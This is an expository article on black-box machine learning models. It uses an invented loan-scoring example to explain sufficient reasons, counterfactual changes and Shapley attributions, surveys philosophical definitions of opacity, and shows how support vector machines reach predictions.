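# Black-box machine learning models and why their predictions are hard to explain

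## A prediction function and three ways to explain its output

In machine learning, a black-box model is a trained model whose predictions people can see but cannot explain. The usual examples are deep neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees. Lenders use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. People affected by a prediction often want to know the reason for it, but "the reason" can mean several things. The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand.

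### Inputs, training and the prediction function

The inputs of a model, which many papers call features, are the variables it uses, such as a person's income or age. Training starts from past cases in which both the inputs and the outcome are known, such as several thousand old loans with a record of whether each borrower repaid. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, until the outputs are close to the recorded outcomes by some measure of error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the result is the prediction function, a rule that turns any list of inputs into an output. "The model" usually means this function.

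In *ML Interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2022) distinguishes understanding this function from understanding how training produced it and from understanding whether it captures anything true about the world. A person can know exactly what the function predicts for every possible applicant without knowing whether its predictions of who will repay are any good.

Take an invented bank that scores loan applicants on three inputs: income in tens of thousands a year (from 0 to 10), missed payments (from 0 to 6) and years with the bank (from 0 to 20). Its prediction function is

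$$\text{score} = -2 + 0.8 \times \text{income} - 0.5 \times \text{missed payments} + 0.02 \times \text{years with the bank}$$

The four parameters are the starting value of -2 and the three multipliers, or coefficients. Statisticians call this kind of model a logistic regression, and real lenders use it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), citing a 2011 company document, reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models using logistic regression and gives interpretability as a motive.

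The score is the log-odds of repayment. If the probability of repayment is p, the odds are p divided by (1 - p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.39; a probability of one half means even odds and log-odds of zero. The detour is useful because a weighted sum can come out at any value, positive or negative, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. To get back from the score to a probability, one computes

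$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{score}}}$$

The bank grants the loan when the score is above zero, which means repayment is more likely than not. One applicant, written (3, 2, 5), earns 30,000, has missed two payments and has been a customer for five years. The score is -2 + 2.4 - 1.0 + 0.1 = -0.5, which gives a repayment probability of 0.38, so the bank refuses the loan.

### The sufficient reason

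One way to explain the refusal is to find a sufficient reason for it, meaning a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the prediction whatever the model's other inputs are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that lets software reject papers. An editor might tell an author that the paper was rejected because it was over ten pages long and its font was smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else about it mattered.

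All the inputs together form a sufficient reason, because fixing every input fixes the output. A sufficient reason is informative when every input in it is needed. With the loan applicant's income fixed at 3 and missed payments at 2, these two inputs and the starting value contribute a total of -0.6 to the score. Years with the bank can add anything from 0 to 0.4, so the score stays between -0.6 and -0.2, and the bank refuses the loan however long the applicant has been a customer. Income and missed payments together are therefore a sufficient reason for the refusal.

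Neither income nor missed payments is sufficient on its own. If missed payments could vary, a clean record would raise the applicant's score to 0.5, as would a high enough salary if income could vary. This check is quick because the function is a plain sum, so we only need to set each free input to the end of its range that most favors the applicant and see whether the decision changes. For some other kinds of model, the same check can take a great deal of computation.

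A sufficient reason guarantees the prediction, but a weaker statement is sometimes more useful. Barceló and colleagues also consider fixing some inputs and counting how many of the possible cases give a positive result. Suppose only the applicant's income of 3 is fixed, and the other two inputs take whole-number values. The bank would grant the loan in 36 of the 147 possible combinations. With that income, refusal is not guaranteed, but it is more common than approval.

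### The smallest change

The applicant may care more about what would reverse the decision than about what settled it. The smallest change is the fewest inputs that must be altered to get a different prediction. In the loan case, changing one input, missed payments, is enough. Reducing missed payments from 2 to 0 raises the score to 0.5 and the probability of repayment to 0.62, and the bank grants the loan. Reducing them to 1 would give a score of exactly zero, which is not enough.

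Raising income alone would also bring the score above zero, once income passes 3.625, or 36,250 a year. Changing only the years with the bank would not work, since even twenty years would leave the score at -0.2. The two changes that work each alter one input, so counting altered inputs cannot distinguish them, although they may differ a great deal to the applicant. The applicant cannot undo a payment missed last year, and may or may not be able to get a raise of more than 6,250.

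Explanations of this type are often called counterfactual. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), in which a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The same paper recommends giving people several different counterfactuals, because the nearest one is not always the most helpful. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) adds that applicants need to know which change would be easiest for them, and the lender does not have that information. A definition that only counts changed inputs leaves this out, so it is convenient mathematically but a poor basis for advice.

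The two kinds of explanation so far are exactly linked. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) treats the sufficient reason as an answer to "why?" and the change as an answer to "why not?", and considers only minimal sets, from which no input can be removed. Every minimal reason shares at least one input with every minimal change, and includes only the inputs needed to do so. In the loan model, changing income alone can reverse the decision, so any set that guarantees the refusal must hold income fixed. The same is true of missed payments. Years with the bank is in no minimal change, so it is in no minimal reason.

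### Attribution

The third kind of explanation divides the score among the inputs. Each input gets a number, called an attribution, for its share in one prediction. Calculating attributions requires a case to compare the applicant with. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this case the baseline and requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score.

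Let the baseline be an average applicant with an income of 4, one missed payment and ten years with the bank, who scores 0.9. The refused applicant scores -0.5, so the gap to divide is -1.4.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Difference | Coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 4 | -1 | 0.8 | -0.8 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Years with the bank | 5 | 10 | -5 | 0.02 | -0.1 |
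| Total | | | | | -1.4 |

Multiplying the coefficient by the difference from the average is a shortcut for linear models; Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give it as a formula. The general method is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide a shared cost fairly among several players. In words: start with the average applicant, switch the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and note how far the score moves at each switch. Do this for every possible order of switching. The Shapley value of an input is the average movement that its own switch produces. In symbols, the value for input i is

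$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all inputs, S runs over every set of inputs without i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the average applicant's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

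For missed payments there are four such sets. With nothing else switched, the second missed payment takes the score from 0.9 to 0.4. It takes the score from 0.1 to -0.4 after income is switched, from 0.8 to 0.3 after years with the bank, and from 0.0 to -0.5 after both. The weights, in the same order, are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Every change is -0.5, so the weighted average is also -0.5. The averaging does make a difference when inputs affect one another, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of a function that multiplies three inputs, each going from 0 to 1. The product stays at zero until the last input is switched, whichever it is, and each input is credited with one third.

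The choice of baseline matters even in the simplest model. Income was the main factor against the refused applicant when the baseline was the average applicant. If the baseline is instead an applicant who has zero for every input and scores -2, income receives an attribution of +2.4, which counts strongly in the refused applicant's favor. Both attributions are correct, but they use different comparisons. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against the all-zero baseline because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, and considers the average a reasonable choice for linear models. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that, for a linear model, using many real applicants as baselines and averaging the results gives the same attributions as using their average as the baseline. A bank could also choose a baseline that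 matches the applicant on inputs the applicant cannot change, as Sundararajan and Najmi suggest for refused loans. Those inputs then receive zero attribution, and the other inputs account for the whole difference in score.

Another choice is how to handle correlated inputs. The calculation above swaps values in regardless of whether the resulting combination is plausible. An alternative fills in the inputs not yet switched with values typical of people who share the ones already switched, which spreads credit across correlated inputs. Chen and colleagues tried this on a linear model that predicted death within five years from four inputs and did not use body mass index. Body mass index still received a share of the credit because it correlates with inputs the model does use.

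They then compared the two methods on loan data from LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by attribution and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time in ranked order. Following the plain swapping method's ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. The other method did better on gene data, where the aim was to find which of 1,000 genes drove a simulated drug response and the particular model was only a means to that end. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan is asking about the bank's model, so the plain swapping method suits that question better.

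Attributions and sufficient reasons can also differ on which inputs matter. In the loan case, years with the bank has an attribution of -0.1 but is not part of the sufficient reason. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input irrelevant if it appears in no irreducible reason, and proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. Something similar happens at the invented bank for an applicant at (4, 4, 5), who scores -0.7. The irreducible reason for the refusal is again income together with missed payments, but income has an attribution of zero because this applicant's income is exactly average, while years with the bank, which is irrelevant, still has -0.1.

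*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes from results like these that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. That seems too strong for the loan model. Having five fewer years with the bank does account for 0.1 of the distance between this applicant and the average one. It is a mistake to read that figure as showing what decided the refusal, but people shown a ranked list of inputs are likely to read it that way.

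### What makes the loan model readable

All of these explanations concern one applicant and are produced after training. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) calls such explanations post hoc and distinguishes them from models that are simple enough for their audience to understand directly. The loan model is simple in this sense, so anyone who has the formula can answer questions about future applicants.

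Räz gives four reasons why linear models are readable. First, they have a simple geometric shape, a flat surface over the space of inputs, though nobody can draw it fully for more than two or three inputs. Second, each coefficient is the strength of one input. Third, the inputs do not interact, so their contributions can be calculated separately and added. Fourth, the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output, which Räz notes is true only of linear models. One more missed payment changes the output by 0.5 whether the applicant is rich or poor. Black-box models lack this last property, and most of them lack the others too.

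The loan model is linear in the log-odds of repayment, not the probability, so its coefficients have the same meaning for every applicant only on the log-odds scale. An extra missed payment multiplies the odds of repayment by about 0.61 for everyone, but it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.38 for someone at even odds and only from 0.95 to 0.92 for someone with a score of 3.

Small decision trees are readable for different reasons. A tree sorts cases into groups by asking a series of questions, and every case in a group gets the same output. Suppose a second bank refuses anyone with more than one missed payment and grants a loan to the rest if their income is above 3. A raise makes no difference for an applicant with two missed payments but may change the outcome for an applicant with none, so no single number describes the effect of income. People can't infer how the tree treats one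 group from how it treats another, but they can still follow it because the questions divide the applicants into groups that are easy to describe. Räz concludes that there are at least two kinds of readability, one based on the form of the function and the other on how the tree divides the cases.

Räz also examines two more flexible types of model. A generalized additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve, so that the tenth year with the bank may count for less than the first, but it still adds up a separate contribution from each input. A reader can plot and inspect each curve. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, also allow products of inputs. A reader can group the terms by how many inputs they involve and plot the groups with one or two. From the four types, Räz identifies four things that affect how readable a model is: the number of inputs, the size of the model,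 how far the response to a single input departs from a straight line, and how many inputs interact and in how complicated a way. Räz does not combine them into a single scale. A small tree may be easy to follow even when several inputs interact in it.

Marques-Silva objects that even models considered readable need explaining. One example is a 15-node tree trained on tic-tac-toe positions. For one position, the path through the tree checks five squares. Two of them are enough to determine the output, though a reader would naturally report all five as the reason. The number of unnecessary checks on a path can grow without limit as inputs are added. The objection is sound, and it applies mildly to the loan formula, which includes years with the bank even though that input has no bearing on this refusal. Someone still has to work out the reason for an output, although a readable function makes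 this easy.

### Where linear models stop being readable

Not every linear model is readable, however. Lipton distinguishes several senses in which a model can be transparent, including simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) uses these terms to classify the models in its benchmark, and counts linear models as decomposable because the sign and size of a coefficient directly indicate an input's contribution.

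The first kind of explanation becomes impractical when a model has too many inputs. The loan score takes three multiplications and three additions. A linear model with 5,000 inputs has the same form, but a person who spent ten seconds on each input would need about fourteen hours to score one applicant, and would probably finish without an overall picture of what mattered. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Räz agrees that models become harder to read as inputs are added, but replies that this is true of every kind of model, not just linear ones. Some training methods push most coefficients to zero, which helps if a few inputs are enough to predict well.

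Coefficients can also mislead a reader who takes them for facts about the world. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Räz grants this too, but treats it as a problem of how the model relates to the world, which leaves the function itself perfectly clear. A loan officer can learn from the -0.5 how much missed payments count, but not why they matter.

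Inputs that nobody can interpret are a bigger obstacle to explanation. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which tend to work from raw or lightly processed data. If the bank's analysts replaced income, missed payments and the other inputs with several dozen blends of account data, labeled only by number, the model would still be linear, each coefficient would still mean the same thing for every applicant, and all three kinds of explanation could still be computed. But a refused applicant would learn that blend 17 was 0.4 and needed to be 0.9, and would not know what to do about it.

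## What makes a model a black box

The loan formula built from numbered blends is fully visible, but a refused applicant could do nothing with it. Whether it counts as a black box depends on the definition, which has changed over time. Engineers first used the term for devices they could not open, while machine learning researchers often use it for models they can inspect but not explain.

### From sealed boxes to trained models

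The term "black box" came into use during the Second World War, in work on radar. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) describes an engineer who receives a sealed box and tries to deduce what is inside by applying voltages to its input terminals and watching its output terminals. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bombsight broke down and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

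The engineer's only evidence is a record of inputs and outputs over time, and Ashby concludes that all knowledge of the box comes from reworking this record. A clinician uses the same method on a patient with brain damage, and a child uses it on a door handle. Ashby applies it even to a bicycle, because the rider can see the chain but not the forces between atoms that hold the metal together. He concludes that "real objects are in fact all Black Boxes". In *A General Black Box Theory* (1963), the philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge gave the approach a general mathematical form. Bunge called the theory superficial because it leaves out the structure of the box.

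Unlike Ashby's engineer, who cannot see inside the box, the developers of a machine learning model can usually print every parameter. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that they are still often the first to ask for an explanation.

### Hidden workings and workings too complex to grasp

People may be unable to explain a model's prediction because the model is secret or because it is too complicated to follow. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, separate these causes and give COMPAS as an example of secrecy alone. COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its owner keeps the calculation private, but the documentation indicates that the calculation is simple enough to understand.

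A model can be secret, complex, both or neither. In the table below, a scorecard is a short list of points that a clerk can add up, much like the loan formula, and a forest is a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

| | Workings open to inspection | Workings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough to grasp | A published short scorecard | A secret short scorecard |
| Too complex to grasp | A published forest of 500 trees | A language model that people reach only through an interface |

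Disclosure solves the problem only in the top row. If the owner of the secret scorecard publishes it, anyone can check a refusal by hand. If the owner of the language model publishes its parameters, people can read every number in it, as they can with the forest, but still not learn why it gave a particular answer. A law that made lenders disclose their models would help applicants refused by a scorecard but do little for those refused by a forest.

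Much of the literature, including *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, uses "black box" for both kinds of case. Several authors have tried to define the term more exactly, and the four cases are a convenient test of their definitions.

### Burrell's three sources of opacity

Philosophers and social scientists usually call the property that makes a model a black box "opacity". Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, as Doboszewski and Elder summarize it, identifies three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) renames them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity, and reports Burrell's complaint that people had often conflated them.

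The table above doesn't include lack of training. An applicant who has never seen a weighted sum won't understand a published scorecard, but an hour's teaching would fix that. No amount of teaching would make the forest understandable, since even the people who built it can't understand it. Burrell's list is useful mainly because each source of opacity needs its own remedy. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure; for lack of training, it is teaching or an independent expert; and for scale, it is a simpler model or a method of explaining the complicated one.

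Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, considers Burrell's notion of opacity a special case, citing a passage where Burrell describes it from the standpoint of someone who receives a decision. Müller sorts opacity by who lacks the knowledge. It is shallow if the person affected does not know how the system reached its output but the institution could find out. It is standard if the experts do not know either, and deep if they could never find out. The criticism seems a little unfair, because Burrell's own list includes scale, which makes models opaque to experts too. But the idea of shallow opacity fits the secret scorecard well, since a bank that tells an applicant "the system has decided" has chosen not to say more. Deep opacity is harder to apply because it requires an argument that no future method could help.

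Burrell lists the causes of opacity but doesn't say exactly what a person lacks when a model is opaque, or how large a model has to be before scale becomes a problem.

### Humphreys and the relevant steps

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined opacity in his work on computer simulations. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) closely examines the 2009 version of his definition, in which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Zednik takes "impossible" to depend on practical limits of time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can reduce the number of essentially opaque systems.

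The definition gives sensible results for the scorecards, since the secret one is opaque to the applicant and clear to the bank's analyst. The forest is a harder case. Suppose each of the 500 trees uses ten questions to reach its vote. If the relevant elements are the votes, an analyst can print all 500 on a few pages. If they are the questions, there are 5,000, and an analyst who spent five seconds on each would finish in about seven hours. The analyst would then know every element of the prediction, so under the definition the forest would no longer be opaque to them, but they probably still couldn't say what about the applicant mattered.

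Beisbart finds a similar difficulty with simulations. If a simulation is divided into large elements, there are few of them and scientists can know them all. If the elements are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart does not think it helps to let relevance depend on a person's interests, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked.

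In 2018 Durán and Formanek proposed a revised definition, under which a process is opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps of the justification for its result. Beisbart takes this to mean that they cannot check it by hand. Opacity then depends on the length of the calculation, which is a poor guide to whether someone can understand the result. A person can check the forest's vote by hand in a working day. Multiplying two 10,000-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 million single-digit products, or more than three years at one a second, yet anyone who knows the method understands why it gives the answer it does.

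Beisbart himself proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition covers both the forest and the multiplication, and it lets us compare how opaque different models are. But it depends on what it means to understand why something happens, and philosophers do not agree on that.

Humphreys later extended the idea to deep networks. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains that Humphreys calls their opacity "representational" because the computer builds its own internal description of the data, which people often cannot match to concepts they have. A psychiatrist who prepares brain scans for a model by hand might choose cortical thickness as an input. A network that derives its own variables from the scans may use one that has no name. This obstacle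 is different from the number of steps, and the language model in the table has both.

None of these definitions implies that an opaque model is unreliable. People can know that a model is usually right without knowing why it gave a certain output. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers who reconstruct images of black holes from sparse radio data can trust machine learning methods they cannot explain, provided that other methods supply independent checks.

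### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton defines the opposite property, transparency, in three forms. Simulatability means a person can do the model's calculation in reasonable time, and decomposability means each part of the model has a meaning. The third form, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Training a linear model can be proven to reach a unique solution, but there is no such proof for deep networks, and developers cannot guarantee in advance that the training method will work on a new problem. Lipton notes that humans are not transparent in any of these ways.

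The forest is decomposable, because each question in each tree has a plain meaning, such as whether income is above 3. But it is not simulatable, because nobody can hold 500 trees in mind at once. Lipton's terms are less useful for the secret scorecard, because Lipton defines them for a person who already has the parameters. The scorecard therefore counts as simulatable, even though the applicant cannot see it and so cannot simulate it.

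A decision tree with 10,000 leaves, or possible endpoints, is hard to classify. If the tree is well balanced, each applicant's case passes through about 14 questions, which a person could follow in a minute or two. But the whole tree has 9,999 questions, which would fill 200 pages at 50 to a page. Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. The tree is simulatable in the second sense but not the first.

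The tree is easy to explain to someone who asks about one refusal but opaque to someone who asks about the bank's policy. A refused applicant can read a sufficient reason off the path, since the inputs in those 14 questions settle the result, although some of them may be unnecessary. To find the smallest change that would reverse the refusal, the applicant would have to compare the path with thousands of other leaves. A regulator who wanted to know whether a higher income ever counts against anyone would have to compare leaves throughout the tree. A computer could make either comparison quickly, but a person with a printout could not.

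### Opacity to whom, and about what

Starting from Humphreys's definition, Zednik argues that the relevant elements depend on the person and the question. In Zednik's example of a bank's loan-risk model, the teller who enters an applicant's details needs to know what kind of data goes in each field and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the model needs to know about the variables between input and output. Applicants and regulators need different information. A complete list of parameters would satisfy few of these people, and it might not satisfy even the engineer, because the patterns a deep network has learned often do not correspond to individual parameters.

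Ashby gave similar advice about very large boxes. If an astronomer asks what a cluster of 20,000 stars will do, the full answer would fill many volumes with numerical tables. On seeing them, the astronomer would realize that they wanted to know something simpler, such as whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc.

Zednik's account works for all four cases in the table and for the large tree. Its weakness, which Beisbart also finds in Humphreys, is that opacity may come to depend on the arbitrary interests of whoever is asking. Beisbart observes that philosophers often call simulations opaque without saying to whom, and suggests that they mean opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability. That standard may be good enough for climate simulations, but it is less suitable for loans, where the applicant and the bank's analyst have different access to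 the model and want different things from it.

Understanding a prediction can also require knowing more than the model's formula. Doboszewski and Elder describe the philosopher Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how programmers have written it in code, and how the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. For example, a bank could publish the correct loan formula while a fault in its software counted every missed payment twice. An applicant refused because of that fault would find that the formula didn't explain the refusal.

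### Opacity of the prediction and opacity of learning

A person can also know a finished model well without understanding how training produced it. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity. Prediction opacity means not knowing why a model makes its predictions. Learning opacity means not understanding how a neural network's parameters change during training, or the phenomena that result.

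Learning opacity affects even designers who have full access to the training process, so secrecy alone cannot explain it. Designers can record every parameter at every step and still be puzzled by what happened. Stein and Raidl give grokking as one example, in which a network fits its training cases early but begins to predict new cases well only much later.

Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to three properties that network training shares with complex systems in nature:

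- **Sensitivity to the starting point.** Training begins from some initial set of parameter values, and small differences between starting values can grow into large differences in the result. Stein and Raidl compare this to a ball on the ridge of a roof.
- **Feedback.** Each adjustment changes the network, and the next adjustment depends on the changed network.
- **Sensitivity to the training data.** The data steer the whole process, much as an environment affects a natural system.

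Networks could not learn as they do without these properties, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. The argument seems strongest for fine detail, such as the exact value a parameter will reach. It less clearly rules out understanding broader features, such as how quickly training converges. Similarly, meteorologists understand why winters are cold even though they cannot forecast the weather on a given day next year.

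Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. A support vector machine classifies a new case by comparing it with selected training cases. Its training problem has a single best solution, so the learning is transparent in Lipton's sense, but the resulting function can be very hard to follow. Conversely, a randomized search through millions of possible scorecards might find a short one that predicts well. It may be impossible to explain why the search ended with that scorecard, but anyone can use it and explain its results.

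*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users cannot understand how or why an update, such as retraining, has changed a model's behavior. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses.

Suppose the invented bank retrains its loan formula and the coefficient for income rises from 0.8 to 1.0, while the other parameters stay the same. The applicant at (3, 2, 5), whom the bank refused with a score of -0.5, now scores 0.1 and gets the loan. Anyone with both formulas can see that the higher income coefficient changed the decision, although the formulas do not show why the new data raised that coefficient. If the model were a 500-tree forest, even identifying what had changed between the two versions would be hard.

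### Which models count

Authors also disagree about which types of model count as black boxes. Herzog and Herzog (2024), in *Towards a potential paradigm shift in health data collection and analysis*, associate black boxes with neural networks, and describe random forests and support vector machines as more explainable and not black boxes. Zednik uses the term much more broadly, treating machine learning systems as characteristically opaque and including support vector machines and even decision trees as examples.

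These authors apply different tests. Herzog and Herzog focus mainly on the variables a model uses. A deep network working on raw data constructs intermediate variables that people find hard to name, whereas a forest uses the inputs its developers gave it. This test is close to Lipton's decomposability, and a forest passes it. Zednik focuses on who determined the model's rule. Developers choose the type of model and the training method, but training sets the parameters, so developers may not know what each parameter contributes. The more common list of black boxes, which includes forests and support vector machines alongside deep networks, depends on whether a person can grasp how the whole function gets from inputs to output.

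Herzog and Herzog's classification is the hardest to defend. They associate explainable models with labeled training data, but developers train many neural networks on labeled data too. They also suggest making support vector machines more explainable with principal component analysis, a technique that condenses many inputs into a few blends. That may help an analyst draw a chart, but an explanation given to a refused applicant would still refer to a blend of inputs, like blend 17. Zednik's test, by contrast, is too broad. It would count the loan formula as a black box because training set its four parameters, even though those parameters are easy to explain.

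A model's type is a poor guide to whether it is a black box. Lipton's point about very large linear models also applies to deep decision trees, while a forest of three shallow trees is small enough to read in full. Statements such as "random forests are black boxes" refer to forests of the size people normally use.

### A working definition

From here on, a black box is a model whose predictions a given person cannot account for because its workings are hidden, too complex to grasp, or both. A person accounts for a prediction by correctly answering their question about it, which may require a sufficient reason, a smallest change, an attribution or something more general. Unless stated otherwise, the person is a trained analyst who has all the model's parameters, so complexity is the only obstacle. A model can have learning opacity without being a black box.

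By this definition, the secret scorecard is a black box to the applicant but not to the bank. The same may be true of the formula with numbered blends, if the analysts who made the blends know what went into them. The language model is a black box to its developers because it is complex, and to its users because it is both complex and secret.

Because the definition is relative to a person, almost any model is a black box to somebody, much as every object was for Ashby. Naming the person mostly solves this problem. A more serious objection is that the definition does not say where "too complex" begins. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is limited enough to confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range could still span both the 14 questions on one path through the large tree and the 9,999 questions in the whole tree, which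 are less than three orders of magnitude apart. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about that tree, ask the same question, and still disagree about whether it is a black box.

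## How support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees reach a prediction

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer, 2020) gives the usual list of black boxes, which sorts models by the method that trained them. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) marks all three of Lipton's kinds of transparency "not applicable" to support vector machines and to tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. Yet each of these methods produces a prediction function that can be written as a one-line formula. The formulas show at what point an analyst who has every parameter can no longer account for a prediction. For some models of each type, the analyst can always account for it.

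### Support vector machines: similarity to stored cases

The score of a support vector machine is a weighted sum of the new case's similarities to selected training cases:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, y_i \, K(x_i, x) + b$$

In this formula x is the new case and the $x_i$ are the stored cases, known as support vectors. The label $y_i$ is +1 if the outcome of stored case i was yes and -1 if it was no, $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that case, and b is a fixed offset. K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. The model predicts yes when the score is above zero.

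A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 when two cases are identical and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that models of this kind are still widely used in science and industry, especially on tabular data.

Suppose the invented bank uses a single input, years with the bank, and has records of three loans. The customers with 0 and 4 years repaid, and the customer with 2 years did not. With the kernel $e^{-(x - x')^2}$, training produces the function

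$$f(x) = 0.683\,e^{-x^2} - 1.367\,e^{-(x-2)^2} + 0.683\,e^{-(x-4)^2} + 0.342$$

Two requirements determine these four numbers. Each stored case must score exactly +1 or -1, to match its outcome, and the weights of the yes cases must add up to the weight of the no case. The table shows how to calculate the score for four applicants, with rounded figures.

| Applicant's years | From the 0-year case | From the 2-year case | From the 4-year case | Offset | Score |
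|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | -0.025 | 0.000 | 0.342 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.251 | -0.503 | 0.000 | 0.342 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.013 | -1.367 | 0.013 | 0.342 | -1.000 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.342 | 0.342 |

The bank refuses applicants who have between about 1.06 and 2.94 years with it and accepts everyone else. The applicant with ten years resembles none of the stored cases, so the offset alone determines the decision, and it would be false to explain the approval by saying "you are like customers who repaid". Still, this support vector machine is not a black box, because it has only one input and three stored cases, and anyone can plot its function and see the decision for every possible applicant.

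### Weights that belong to past cases

None of the four numbers in the formula measures the effect of an input. In the support vector machine, 1.367 is the weight of a particular customer who failed to repay, whereas -0.5 in the loan formula with coefficients was the effect of a missed payment. If the bank added income and missed payments to its records, or even used 5,000 inputs, the formula would still have one weight per stored case and an offset. The inputs appear only inside the kernel. *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) describes the kernel representation as largely a black box with respect to the original inputs.

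A reader can easily follow the explanation that the applicant resembles customers 14 and 212, who repaid, more than customer 88, who did not, but the kernel that measures this resemblance is harder to interpret. It combines all the differences between two people into one number, and the effects of those differences do not simply add up. Suppose an applicant matches a stored case except for one unit of income. With the Gaussian kernel above, that gap lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.368, a loss of 0.632. If the two also differ by one year with the bank, the same income gap lowers the similarity from 0.368 to 0.135, a loss of only 0.233. The effect of income therefore depends on the applicant's other inputs, in a different way for each stored case. The score then adds up hundreds or thousands of these effects, some positive and some negative.

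*Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to data that no boundary separates without errors, and tested it on handwritten digits. The larger data set had 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Cortes and Vapnik trained ten classifiers, one per digit, which each kept between 989 and 2,765 of these images. To classify a new image, the ten classifiers together compute 18,162 similarities to the images they kept. They misclassified 1.1% of the test images.

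Cortes and Vapnik quote a remark from the report on that benchmark that the classifier would do just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image by the same rule. The kernel compares two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results, so the order of the pixels doesn't matter. A person explaining why a digit is a 7 points to a horizontal stroke and a slanted one, but strokes depend on which dark pixels are neighbors, and this model doesn't use that information.

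The same function can also be written with a coefficient for each of many combinations of the inputs, such as products of several pixels. Cortes and Vapnik show that a kernel machine is a linear model in a much larger space whose coordinates are these combinations. For one of their kernels, applied to images of 256 pixels, that space has about 10^16 coordinates, so nobody could write out the function in this form. Written in terms of past cases, each classifier needed only about 190 stored images out of 7,300.

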